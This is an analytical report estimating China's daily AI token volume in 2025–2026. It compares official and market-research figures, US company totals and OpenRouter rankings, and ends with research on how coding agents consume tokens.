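Doubao and MiMo are the only large models with a published daily token total from around March 2026. Their totals add up to 121 trillion tokens a day, or 86 percent of the official 140 trillion, which leaves 19 trillion for all other providers in China combined.

That comparison slightly overstates ByteDance's share. On 24 March, Liu gave an average for the month, while Volcano Engine's 120 trillion dates from 2 April. If Doubao's volume was doubling every three months, it averaged about 100 trillion over the first three weeks of March, or a little over 70 percent of the national figure. Adding Xiaomi and the rough estimate for Alibaba's platform brings the total to about 117 trillion. That leaves about 23 trillion for Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, the telecoms companies, Alibaba's own apps and all organisations that run models on their own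 servers.

This is possible, but it would leave little room for other companies' internal use. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also have search engines, shopping sites, chatbots and office software in which to use AI. If Alibaba's internal use were four times its sales to customers, as ByteDance's was in May 2025, Alibaba alone would have processed about 80 trillion tokens a day, and the national total would have been well above 140 trillion. ByteDance may use AI far more heavily than its rivals do, but it is at least as likely that the NDA's figure includes ByteDance's internal use and misses much of everyone else's, as would happen if the agency relied on totals that companies had announced. On this evidence, 140 trillion is more likely to be too low than too high as a count of all the tokens Chinese companies process.

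The same comparison for earlier dates shows that the official count has not always covered the same things. The NDA put national volume at over 1 trillion tokens a day at the start of 2025, when Doubao alone was processing about 4 trillion. IDC's narrower measure of public cloud use was already 1.6 trillion that January. Unless the NDA's "over 1 trillion" meant more than 4 trillion, its figure left out most of ByteDance's use.

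Doubao's growth also makes the official total for 2025 harder to reconcile with the official daily figures. If Doubao's usage grew at a constant percentage rate between successive dates in the table, it came to roughly 8,000 trillion tokens for the year. Subtracting that from the official total of 21,100 trillion leaves about 13,000 trillion for other companies, or an average of 36 trillion a day. But the official daily figures leave other companies less than 14 trillion a day in the middle of the year and about 40 trillion at the end. They could hardly have averaged 36 trillion a day with that growth, so the annual total must include usage that the daily figures for early and mid-2025 did not.

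### Which June figure fits better

Doubao's volume in June exceeded CCID's 175 trillion for the whole country, so CCID's figure can be correct only for a narrower category, such as one that excludes ByteDance's internal use. Excluding internal use would be odd if the official 140 trillion for March included it, and the March figure is hard to explain without it. If the internal share was still 80 percent in March, customers outside ByteDance would have accounted for about 24 trillion of Doubao's tokens. IDC gives Volcano Engine about half of the public cloud market, so the whole market would have been about 50 trillion. The other 90 trillion in the official figure would have had to come from organisations running their own models and from the apps of ByteDance's rivals.

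CCTV Finance's figure of over 500 trillion is large enough to include Doubao's tokens, but it implies that all other providers together processed 320 trillion tokens a day in June, up from about 40 trillion in March. That would be eightfold growth in three months, while Doubao grew by about 80 percent. Alibaba grew sixfold over the winter, so a single platform can grow at something like this pace, but an entire industry is much less likely to.

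If Doubao's share of the national total stayed between 73 and 86 percent, the total in June was about 210 to 250 trillion, between the reported figures of 175 trillion and 500 trillion. This is lower than the estimate of at least 300 trillion based on Doubao's share in mid-2025, because its share of the official figure had risen since then. So 500 trillion is the better fit for a count of everything Chinese companies process, and 175 trillion is too low, but neither fits the series that ended with 140 trillion. The larger figure probably reflects a wider count as well as growth.

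Tencent executive Tang Daosheng has also used the larger figure. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that at an event in Shenzhen in October 2026, he put the daily average for July at more than 500 trillion. Tang runs a business that would have data on its own volume, but he did not announce that volume, and the 500 trillion figure had already been in the press for two months. His use of the figure shows that a large provider finds it credible, but it is not a second measurement.

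### How market researchers count

Estimates of China's token use in 2025 differ by a factor of more than 12, mainly because the firms that make them count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Tokens in 2025 | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Businesses' calls to models on public clouds | 1,944 trillion | 5.3 trillion |
| Frost & Sullivan | Business use of models | About 8,600 trillion (from half-year averages) | 24 trillion |
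| NDA | National total, scope not defined | 21,100 trillion | 58 trillion |
| iiMedia Research | National total | 24,619 trillion | 67 trillion |

IDC has the clearest definition. It counts the tokens that businesses generate when they call models through public cloud platforms. It excludes models on organisations' own servers and, Cheng Zi notes, ByteDance's own apps and internal use. IDC's figures for 2025 are consistent with one another. Lu puts the market at 1.6 trillion tokens a day in January and 9.6 trillion at the end of December, and the annual average of 5.3 trillion falls between them.

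In 2025, Volcano Engine had 49.5 percent of the market IDC measures, or about 960 trillion tokens. That is an eighth of what Doubao appears to have processed that year, which is consistent with Guosen's estimate that more than 80 percent of Doubao's use was internal. IDC's total is therefore a poor guide to the size of the national figure, but a better one to what businesses buy.

For *中国GenAI市场洞察* (2025), the consulting firm Frost & Sullivan surveyed 700 people who run IT departments, technical teams or AI projects at companies in finance, manufacturing, the internet sector and other industries. It estimated that businesses used 2.2 trillion tokens a day in the second half of 2024 and 10.2 trillion in the first half of 2025. A later edition put the daily figure for the second half of 2025 at 37 trillion, according to Aigazine. Surveys can include companies that run models on their own servers,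 which a count of cloud traffic would miss. But the total depends heavily on how the firm scales up the 700 managers' answers, and a few very large users could distort it.

The two firms also disagree about who leads the market. IDC ranked Volcano Engine first in the first half of 2025, with 49.2 percent, while Frost & Sullivan put Alibaba's Qwen models first with 17.7 percent, ahead of Doubao with 14.1 percent and DeepSeek with 10.3 percent. Frost & Sullivan's share for Doubao comes to 1.4 trillion tokens a day and IDC's share for Volcano Engine to 1.5 trillion, so the firms nearly agree on ByteDance's business volume but differ on the size of the rest of the market.

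The difference probably comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. IDC credits tokens to the cloud that processes them, while Frost & Sullivan credits them to the model's developer. If a manufacturer runs Qwen on its own servers, Frost & Sullivan's survey adds those tokens to Alibaba's share, but IDC does not credit them to any company. KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* reports that Alibaba prefers to compare total AI cloud revenue, including chip rental, where it claims first place, while ByteDance, which has large volume and low prices, emphasises tokens.

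iiMedia Research has the broadest estimate and the least explanation. It gives its 2025 total to the nearest tenth of a trillion without setting out what it includes. Precision of that kind suggests a model's output more than a count.

### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

IDC expects token use on public clouds to grow about 20-fold in 2026, to 40,000 trillion for the year. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) presents the forecast as echoing the official data, but unlike that data, the forecast covers only business use of public clouds. It averages 110 trillion tokens a day, compared with 9.6 trillion a day at the start of the year. To meet it at a constant growth rate, daily volume would have to reach about 425 trillion by the end of December, which is 44 times the level a year earlier, compared with sixfold growth in 2025.

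Lu calls this a high-growth scenario that depends on four conditions being met. Models that handle images and video must keep improving, businesses must adopt agents on a large scale, computing capacity must not run seriously short, and regulation must stay stable. IDC also expects revenue to rise only sixfold, from 3.07 billion to 18.6 billion yuan, which implies that the average price of a token will fall by about 70 percent.

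The evidence since then is mixed. The forecast requires volume to multiply by about 2.6 each quarter, and Alibaba's platform grew much faster over the winter. The number of companies using more than 1 trillion tokens a year on Volcano Engine rose from 100 to 200 between the end of 2025 and June 2026. At the forecast's rate, Volcano Engine's half of the market would have reached about 32 trillion tokens a day by the end of June. That would be 18 percent of Doubao's volume, up from about 8 percent in December, which is a large shift towards outside customers in six months, but possible. The condition about computing capacity looks the least likely to be met, given MiniMax's limits on traffic and the shortages that Cheng Zi reports across the industry.

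iiMedia Research forecasts a national total of 111,800 trillion tokens for 2026, or 306 trillion a day. Whether this proves right depends almost entirely on which June figure is correct. If daily volume kept rising by 12 or 13 trillion a month, as CCID's figure suggests, the year's total would be about 64,000 trillion, little more than half the forecast. If volume passed 500 trillion in June and then merely stayed there, the total would exceed the forecast.

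Forecasts made a few weeks ahead have been close. In December 2025 an industry expert told Caixin that public cloud use for the year might exceed 2,000 trillion tokens (*Surge in Model Token Use to Send China's AI Market Value Soaring*, 2025), and IDC's eventual figure was 3 percent below that. Forecasts several years ahead differ too widely to be of much use. iiMedia expects about 7 million trillion tokens in 2030. In IDC's high-growth scenario, volume grows by an average of 1,155 percent a year, from 114 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 445 million trillion in 2030. That is 63 times iiMedia's forecast, even though IDC's covers a smaller part of the market.

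In another forecast, which CnTechPost reported in March 2026, IDC expects China to have 350 million active agents by 2031 and token use to grow more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate, volume would be 24 million times larger after five years. If it started from 140 trillion tokens a day, each agent would then be using almost 10 trillion a day, roughly what all the businesses in IDC's public cloud market used together at the end of 2025. The rate can only make sense if it refers to agents' own token use and starts from a very small base.

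## How China compares with the United States

The United States has no official token count, and no research group appears to have estimated one. The nearest equivalent to China's 140 trillion tokens a day is the total reported by American companies, which omits some of the largest companies. The claim that China leads is based mostly on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models and publishes the volumes. Its rankings show strong demand for Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of how much AI either country uses. American companies together probably processed at least 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, though many of their users are outside the United States.

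### What American companies publish

Google reports the broadest total. On its *Q3 earnings call* in October 2025, it said it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion) "across all our surfaces", up from the 980 trillion it announced that July. By May 2026, its consumer and developer products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. These totals equal about 32 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, 43 trillion in October and 105 trillion in May. If growth was steady between October and May, Google was processing about 80 trillion a day in March 2026.

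Google also reports how many tokens its customers use directly through its API. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, puts this use at 16 billion tokens a minute in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly 32 billion in the third, or about 23 trillion and 46 trillion a day. API customers therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of Google's tokens in the spring. Most of the rest came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot.

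ByteDance also uses most of its tokens itself, so it is a better match for Google than China as a whole. In October 2025 Google was ahead, processing 43 trillion tokens a day when Doubao had recently passed 30 trillion. At the end of the year both were processing around 60 trillion. By the middle of May 2026 Doubao was processing about 150 trillion a day and Google about 105 trillion. This is better evidence of a Chinese lead in volume than any platform ranking, although it compares only two companies, and neither total separates cached tokens from the rest.

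Microsoft's figures are older and much narrower. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the APIs of Foundry, the company's platform for selling access to models, had processed over 500 trillion tokens "this year". That is 1.4 trillion a day if he meant the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Yang (2026), in *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, assigns the total to the first half of 2025. That would double the daily rate, but it would still be far below Google's. In his prepared remarks in October 2026, Nadella gave no token total but said Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year (Microsoft, *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

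On an earlier call about the first three months of 2026, Microsoft said that over 300 customers were on track to process more than 1 trillion tokens each on Foundry that year. By this measure of large outside customers, Microsoft was ahead of ByteDance's Volcano Engine, which had 200 in June 2026.

Yang reports that OpenAI's API was handling about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. This figure excludes ChatGPT, which is probably the largest gap in the American figures. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler estimated that consumers use more than twice as many tokens with OpenAI as with Gemini, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. Sandler also thought that Google processed the most tokens of any AI lab "by a wide margin". No daily total appears to be public for Anthropic, Amazon or Meta.

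Fireworks AI runs models for other businesses. Its volume rose from 15 trillion tokens a day in April 2026 to 40 trillion in mid-July, according to I/O Fund's *AI token demand shattering forecasts*.

| Company | What the figure covers | Date | Tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Consumer and developer products | October 2025 | Over 43 trillion | Google |
| Google | Consumer and developer products | May 2026 | Over 105 trillion | PC Gamer |
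| Google | Customers' API use only | First quarter of 2026 | 23 trillion | Rijo |
| Google | Customers' API use only | Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 46 trillion | Rijo |
| OpenAI | API only, without ChatGPT | October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | Yang |
| Microsoft | Foundry APIs | Year to June 2025 | Over 1.4 trillion | Nadella |
| Fireworks AI | Models it runs for other businesses | April 2026 | 15 trillion | I/O Fund |
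| Fireworks AI | Models it runs for other businesses | July 2026 | 40 trillion | I/O Fund |

### Is 140 trillion more than the American total?

Google's estimated 80 trillion for March, Fireworks AI's 15 trillion, OpenAI's 8.6 trillion and Microsoft's 1.4 trillion add up to about 105 trillion tokens a day. This is almost certainly too low for American companies as a whole, because it leaves out ChatGPT, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, and the OpenAI figure was five months old by March. If OpenAI's API grew as fast as Google's over the winter, that would add another 11 trillion. The total would then reach 140 trillion if the missing services together processed 24 trillion a day, less than a third of Google's volume.

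Counting the tokens used within each country could give a different result. Google's products are used worldwide, and the Gemini app has over a billion monthly users, about three times the population of the United States, but most of ByteDance's volume reportedly comes from China. People and businesses in China may therefore use more tokens than those in the United States, even if American companies process more. None of the companies publishes the breakdown by country that would settle this.

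An earlier estimate, published by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz in September 2025 as *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, put the combined total for Google, Microsoft's Azure cloud, OpenAI, Anthropic and six smaller cloud companies at 88 trillion tokens a day. He described some of his inputs as estimates "from thin air". He gave Azure 33 trillion a day, the same as Google and more than 20 times Microsoft's own figure for Foundry. Microsoft had reported about 100 trillion tokens for one quarter, or 33 trillion a month, so Tunguz may have mistaken a monthly figure for a daily one. Replacing his Azure figure with 1.4 trillion a day reduces the total to about 56 trillion.

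The most careful independent estimate covers the whole world. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, from the research group Epoch AI, first calculates how many tokens the world's AI chips could produce. It models the time they need to read a request and write the answer. It allows for the common time-saving practices of splitting long inputs into chunks and having a quick method draft several tokens for the main model to check. It then adjusts the results to match a public collection of real tests. For a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the chips in place at the end of 2025 could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, or 43 trillion to 1,700 trillion a day, depending on the length of the requests.

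Epoch AI estimates demand from rougher evidence, including the growth in Google's totals and an extrapolation from token use at the largest technology companies to all the world's software engineers. Its estimate is 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, or about 17 trillion to 346 trillion a day. Google's total for May and China's for March add up to 245 trillion a day, so the lower part of this range is too low unless it counts only output tokens. The estimate has no breakdown by country, so it cannot be used to rank China and the United States.

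### The OpenRouter rankings

OpenRouter gives developers a single API for more than 400 models. A developer names a model in the request, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs the model, returns the answer and charges for the tokens. Yang says more than five million developers use it.

News reports compare the two countries by adding up the OpenRouter volumes of each country's models. CGTN reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had handled 4.69 trillion tokens in one week and were ahead of American ones for the second week running. Yang counted five weeks in the lead by 5 April, so that lead began in the first full week of March. Global Times dates the first monthly lead to February, so Chinese models may have taken the lead, lost it and regained it.

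Chinese models must also have lost the lead at some point in April, because two counts of their consecutive weeks in front both start in the week of 27 April. Eastmoney's *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (2026) counts 31 weeks up to 29 November, and Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) counts 13 weeks up to 26 July.

| Week in 2026 | All models | Chinese models | American models | Not attributed to either | Source |
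|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 5 April | 27 trillion | 12.96 trillion | 3.03 trillion | 11 trillion | Yang |
| 23 to 29 November | 252 trillion | 165.94 trillion | 13.94 trillion | 72 trillion | Eastmoney |

National Business Daily calculated that Chinese models handled 11.9 times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter in November. But the newspaper counted only the nine most-used models, of which seven appear to be Chinese and two American. Another 72 trillion tokens went to models further down the list. If all of those models were American, the American total would be 86 trillion tokens, and Chinese models would still be clearly ahead, with about 1.9 times as many. If some were Chinese and none were American, the ratio would be higher than 11.9.

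China's lead in early April is less certain. If Yang's figures also leave out the less popular models, American models could have handled as many as 14 trillion tokens that week, slightly more than the 12.96 trillion reported for Chinese models.

The cut-off also distorts the weekly changes. Eastmoney reports that American volume fell by 27 percent, or about 5.3 trillion tokens, in the November week. But a free model from the American chip company Nvidia had dropped out of the top nine. The week before, it had ranked above Zhipu's GLM 5.3, which had about 3.4 trillion tokens. Removing the Nvidia model from the count therefore accounts for at least 3.4 trillion of the reported fall, even if developers kept using it almost as much as before.

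One model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017, handled 100 trillion tokens that week, which was 60 percent of the Chinese total and 40 percent of all OpenRouter traffic. I/O Fund put OpenRouter's total volume for a week in May at 25 trillion tokens, a quarter of what this one model handled.

### Why the rankings do not measure national use

OpenRouter lists each model under the company that developed it, so if a programmer in Texas uses a DeepSeek model, the tokens count toward the Chinese total. This seems to happen a lot. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, is quoted by Yang as saying that Chinese models are "disproportionately represented in agent workflows run by US companies". Some of China's lead over the United States on OpenRouter therefore comes from Americans using Chinese models.

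OpenRouter's users are also unusual. According to Yang, a study by the company and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that programming had grown from 11 percent of use to more than half. Automated agents produced more than half of the output tokens. The typical heavy user is therefore a developer who has built a model into software. The rankings leave out consumer products such as Doubao's own app and the AI answers in Google Search, which make up much of both countries' totals. Doubao accounts for most of China's reported volume but is not among the five Chinese models that Eastmoney names.

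Most large customers have little reason to use OpenRouter, since they can negotiate a contract and price with a model company or cloud provider. In the first quarter of 2026, Google's API customers alone used 23 trillion tokens a day. The American models in the early April count handled 0.43 trillion a day on OpenRouter, less than a fiftieth as much. The Chinese models handled 1.85 trillion a day, or 1.3 percent of the official 140 trillion. Either country's models could lead on OpenRouter without leading in the other 98 or 99 percent of use.

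Price affects the rankings too. OpenRouter users can often switch models by changing a name in their software, so large, repetitive jobs tend to go to cheap or free models that are good enough. Yan Yijun, a MiniMax representative, told China Media Group that some foreign models cost over ten times as much as Chinese ones of similar performance, CGTN reports. MiniMax has a commercial interest in making this claim. If the price difference were tenfold for all models, customers would have spent almost as much on the 14 trillion American tokens in the November ranking as on the 166 trillion Chinese ones.

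### Foreign use of Chinese models

OpenRouter's data is more useful as evidence of foreign demand for Chinese models, which Chinese officials and media discuss under the slogan "token going global". Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told Global Times that the main overseas use is programming. He said that Chinese models could not handle complex software projects until recently, but that some were now roughly level with mainstream American ones. He thought further growth would depend on the models, low prices and faster hardware.

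Company accounts confirm that foreigners pay for Chinese AI, though the sums are still small. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reports that MiniMax had revenue of $79 million in 2025, 70 percent of it (about $55 million) from overseas. At $0.42 per million output tokens, the price Yang gives for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, $55 million would buy some 130 trillion tokens, or 0.36 trillion a day. Input tokens usually cost less, so the same money could buy several times as many, but even 2 trillion a day would be only 3 percent of China's official average for 2025. MiniMax also earns money from consumer apps, so its overseas revenue is an imperfect guide to token sales.

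Revenue figures miss a large part of foreign use, because companies abroad can run open Chinese models themselves. When a company downloads a Chinese model and runs it in an American data centre, no Chinese provider processes the tokens, and the developer often earns nothing from them. This use is not a token export, whereas a foreign customer's paid use of MiniMax's API is.

The second kind of use can be hard to see from outside. Users discovered that Composer 2, a model from the American coding company Cursor, was built on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor co-founder later said it had been "a miss" not to mention this at the start, according to Gordon. Microsoft's revenue from open models on Foundry grew tenfold in the year to autumn 2026, but the company did not say how much of it came from Chinese models.

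Downloads are a poor measure of use. Wang Weiming, chief engineer of China's industry ministry, said in the summer of 2026 that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, Xinhua reports. That exceeds the world's population, so it cannot be a count of users. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, and a downloaded model may process billions of tokens or none.

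OpenRouter's rankings count a Chinese model's tokens as Chinese no matter which company runs the model. A request for an open DeepSeek model, for example, may go to DeepSeek or to an American company running a copy. In the November week, the ranked Chinese models handled about 24 trillion tokens a day. If Chinese data centres had processed all of them, the tokens would have equalled 14 percent of CCID's national figure for June or 5 percent of CCTV Finance's. The true share was probably lower, because some were processed abroad and China's total likely grew after June.

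## Measurements of how many tokens AI tasks use

OpenRouter's weekly token volume grew about ninefold between early April and late November 2026, though the number of developers using it probably grew much more slowly. Token volume can grow faster than the number of users because it is the number of users multiplied by the tasks each user gives AI per day, the model calls per task, and the tokens per call. If each of these four numbers grew 5.6-fold, the total would grow 1,000-fold, which is the official figure for China's growth from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025.

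### What changed in China

New users can explain only part of that growth. China has about 1.4 billion people, so the number of users could have grown 1,000-fold only if no more than 1.4 million people were using AI at the start of 2024. Baidu and other companies had opened chatbots to the public months earlier, and the true number was certainly much higher.

Neither officials nor the large companies appear to publish the number of tasks per user, but Alibaba Cloud's figures give an indirect indication. The number of customers on its Model Studio platform grew eightfold in the year to March 2026, according to Chen Cun in *面向Agent，阿里云全栈重构*. If that growth was steady, the number of customers grew about 1.7-fold each quarter. The platform's token use had grown sixfold in three months, so tokens per customer would have grown about 3.5-fold. The figures don't show whether customers ran more tasks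 or used more tokens on each one.

The number of calls per task has probably changed the most, because agents make many more calls than chatbots. Zheng Weimin told Global Times that planning a three-day business trip, with flights, hotels and meals, could take 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question, a wide range because he was estimating rather than measuring.

Calls have also become longer. On OpenRouter, the average request grew from about 1,500 input tokens in early 2024 to more than 6,000 in late 2025, and the average answer grew from about 150 tokens to 400. The average call, counting both, became about four times as large. If calls in China grew by the same factor, the number of calls must have risen about 250-fold to produce the official growth.

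Some of that 250-fold rise may never have happened, because the NDA's early figures probably missed much of the use.

### An agent that rereads its history

Agents use so many tokens mainly because they resend the record of their work at every step, and each action, such as opening a file, makes that record longer. Caching makes the repeated part cheaper, but *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that it does not reduce the number of tokens processed.

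Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and background, adds 2,000 tokens at each step and takes 50 steps. The first call reads 10,000 tokens, the second 12,000 and the last 108,000. The total input is:

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,950,000 tokens

Only 108,000 of these tokens were new when the model read them, and the other 2,842,000 (96 percent) were repeats. A company that counts cached tokens could therefore report 27 times as much input for this task as one that doesn't.

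The table compares the agent with the chats described earlier. It assumes that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step and that the rest are results from other software.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Repeated share of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question with a short answer | 200 | 300 | None |
| One question with 2,000 reasoning tokens | 200 | 2,300 | None |
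| Conversation of ten questions | 24,500 | 3,000 | 92% |
| Agent taking 50 steps | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | 96% |

The agent uses about 6,000 times as many tokens as the single short answer and about 108 times as many as the whole conversation. Longer tasks widen the gap, because the repeated input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. An agent that took 100 steps would read 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many as one that took 50. Developers can reduce the repeated input by having the agent summarise or drop older parts of the record, but it may lose something it needs later.

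### Tests of coding agents

Measurements of real agents show totals of this size. The largest experiment, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent has to fix real faults in open-source software. It tested eight models from 2025: three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Each model attempted every task four times through the same agent program, OpenHands, for a total of 16,000 runs.

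On average, an agent task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn code reasoning problem. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research, puts this experiment's input-to-output ratio at more than 150 to 1. The ratio in the example above is 118 to 1.

Bai and colleagues attribute the gap to "exponential growth" in input tokens, but that overstates the growth. If each step adds a similar number of tokens, total input grows quadratically, as in the example.

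They also followed one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, through the stages of its work. It used 30 percent of its calls to search and read code, 34 percent to make the repair and 17 percent for testing. The rest came at the beginning and end. Cached input was the largest category of tokens at every stage. In one run they traced call by call, the agent called the model 31 times to fix a single fault.

Token use depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, and large differences remained on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved. A country's token volume could therefore rise or fall considerably if its developers switched models while doing the same work.

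The task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest, but token use was a poor guide to how hard people thought a task was. Of the tasks that experts expected a programmer to finish in under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

Other experiments varied the conditions of the work:

- *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) changed how tidy the code was while keeping the agent and the task the same. Input still made up most of the tokens.
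- *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) changed the programming language. Agents could use far more tokens in less common languages, partly because they struggled with the syntax. Some wrote a first version in Python and then translated it.
- *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) changed the task description, from one that gave the agent the solution to one that contained only the raw output of failed tests.

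In the last of these experiments, token use varied by a factor of 1.34 when an agent repeated a task with the same description, and no description made this spread wider or narrower. Bai and colleagues found much more variation. The largest of four runs used about twice as many tokens as the smallest on average, and up to 30 times as many in the extreme case. This variation is a serious problem for a customer whose bill could double, but it matters little for a national total because the differences largely cancel out over millions of tasks.

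### Extra tokens and success rates

The extra tokens did not reliably produce better results. When Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four attempts at a task by cost, the success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Agents in the expensive attempts often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Models that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did well with few tokens, while Kimi K2 used the most and solved the fewest.

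This does not show that the extra tokens made the results worse, because an agent that goes wrong early will often keep trying, so failure can also cause high token use. The 100 tasks that no model solved support this explanation. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on each of them than on the tasks every model solved, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. Token totals therefore include failed work, which can use more tokens than successful work.

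Agents can also waste tokens after they succeed. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, agents could see and run all the tests, yet some kept revising programs that had already passed. The experiment did not involve large existing codebases, so its results may not apply to everyday commercial programming.

Additional instructions are another source of waste. A "skill" is a package of instructions that a user adds to an agent. *Token不经济* (Li Gang, 2026), an article from Tencent's research institute on tokens that produce little of value, reports that 79.6 percent of the public skills tested for software work did not raise agents' success rate. The average gain was 1.2 percentage points, while some skills increased token use by as much as 451 percent.

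### Several agents, reasoning and images

Some systems divide a job among several agents, which use additional tokens to communicate with each other. ChatDev, for example, assigns agents roles in an imaginary software company. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) measured ChatDev's token use with GPT-5 and found that reviewing and revising the code took 59.4 percent of the tokens, far more than writing the first version. Li Gang reports that nearly 40 percent of the tokens in ChatDev's review stage were used to pass on information the system already had.

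Input made up 53.9 percent of ChatDev's tokens, a much smaller share than in the experiment by Bai and colleagues. This is probably because ChatDev's agents work in separate stages and do not all reread one growing record. Using several agents therefore does not necessarily increase repetition, though it may increase the amount of text they write.

The design of the system also determines which agent uses the tokens. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) compared seven agent programs. In OWL, which has two agents, one of them used 92.8 percent of the tokens in software development. In the single-agent programs, editing used 45 to 49 percent of the tokens in software development and 73 to 80 percent in finding security flaws.

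Reasoning tokens affect chats far more than agents. In the table above, 2,000 reasoning tokens multiply the size of a single answer by five. In a coding task with 150 input tokens for every output token, doubling the output with reasoning tokens would add less than 1 percent to the total, unless the agent kept the reasoning in its record and sent it back at every later step, which would add more.

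Changing the tokenizer can have a larger effect. Li Gang reports that, in tests, the tokenizer Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 increased the number of tokens in technical documents by 47 percent on average and in high-resolution images by 201 percent. An image that had taken 1,600 tokens would take about 4,800. None of these experiments measured video generation.

### Agents' share of real use

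An Xiaopeng said that agents overtook people in token use in February 2026 and were using five times as many tokens as people by August, according to Xing Can (2026) in China City News. These appear to be the only published figures of this kind from a large Chinese provider. Xing does not mention whether An was describing Alibaba Cloud, China or the world, or where he got the data.

The figures match OpenRouter's closely. JRJ's *半年拉开5.2倍差距！人类彻底掉队* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial website, reports that agents caught up with people on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, when each used about 0.51 trillion tokens a day. By 10 August, agents were using 7.3 trillion a day, 5.2 times the 1.4 trillion used by people. JRJ published the article on 26 August, two days before the expo where An spoke. He may have been quoting OpenRouter, in which case his statement is not separate evidence about China.

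OpenRouter's data shows that agents' share of tokens on its platform reached 71 percent in August, up from 2 percent a year earlier, while people's share fell from 57 to 15 percent. Agents produced 88 percent of the combined increase in tokens from agents and people between February and August. But 41 percent of tokens were in neither group a year earlier, compared with 14 percent in August, so better labelling could explain some of the apparent rise. SaaStr reports that only half of OpenRouter's volume comes from outside the United States, so China's share must be smaller still.

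Most of the agents' tokens were repeats, as the 50-step example would suggest. More than 85 percent were cached input, which is text that a model has already read, according to OpenRouter data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in August 2026 and the marketing news site PPC Land relayed. Cached tokens also accounted for nearly all of the relative growth in token use. Without them, agents would have used at most 1.1 trillion tokens a day in August, less than the 1.4 trillion used by people. The comparison is not exact, because some of the people's tokens were cached too, but agents' lead depends largely on whether one counts cached tokens.

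A few heavy users can also account for much of the growth. PPC Land reports OpenAI data showing that the typical company's output tokens roughly doubled, while those of the top tenth of companies grew more than seventeenfold since April 2025. Output contains no cached tokens, so repeated input cannot directly explain this difference.

Some people in China use similarly extreme amounts. In the Caijing magazine article *一人一周烧掉20亿Token，得到了三个“反常识”*, Wu Junyu (2026) describes one person who used more than 2 billion tokens in a week and says that others also use over 100 million a day. If 1.4 million people, or one in every thousand in China, each used 100 million a day, they would account for the entire official 140 trillion.

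### The spread of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source program for building a personal assistant that runs commands, attracted more attention in China than any other agent. It became popular in February 2026, and in March people queued for help installing it on their laptops (Gordon, 2026, *'Raise a lobster'*). CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, credits it with setting off competition between American and Chinese technology companies over agents.

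Chinese companies quickly made OpenClaw easier to use. Alibaba released an app for people who cannot program, and ByteDance and Tencent added OpenClaw features to their office software, according to Caixin Global (2026). In March, Tencent launched ClawBot, which appears as a contact in WeChat, an app with over a billion monthly users. TechRadar's *Why is OpenClaw so popular in China?* reports that local governments also offered incentives, including free computing credits and cash rewards in a district of Shenzhen and up to 1 million yuan for outstanding contributors in Wuxi and other cities. It also cites a finding by the security company SecurityScorecard that China had overtaken the United States in OpenClaw use.

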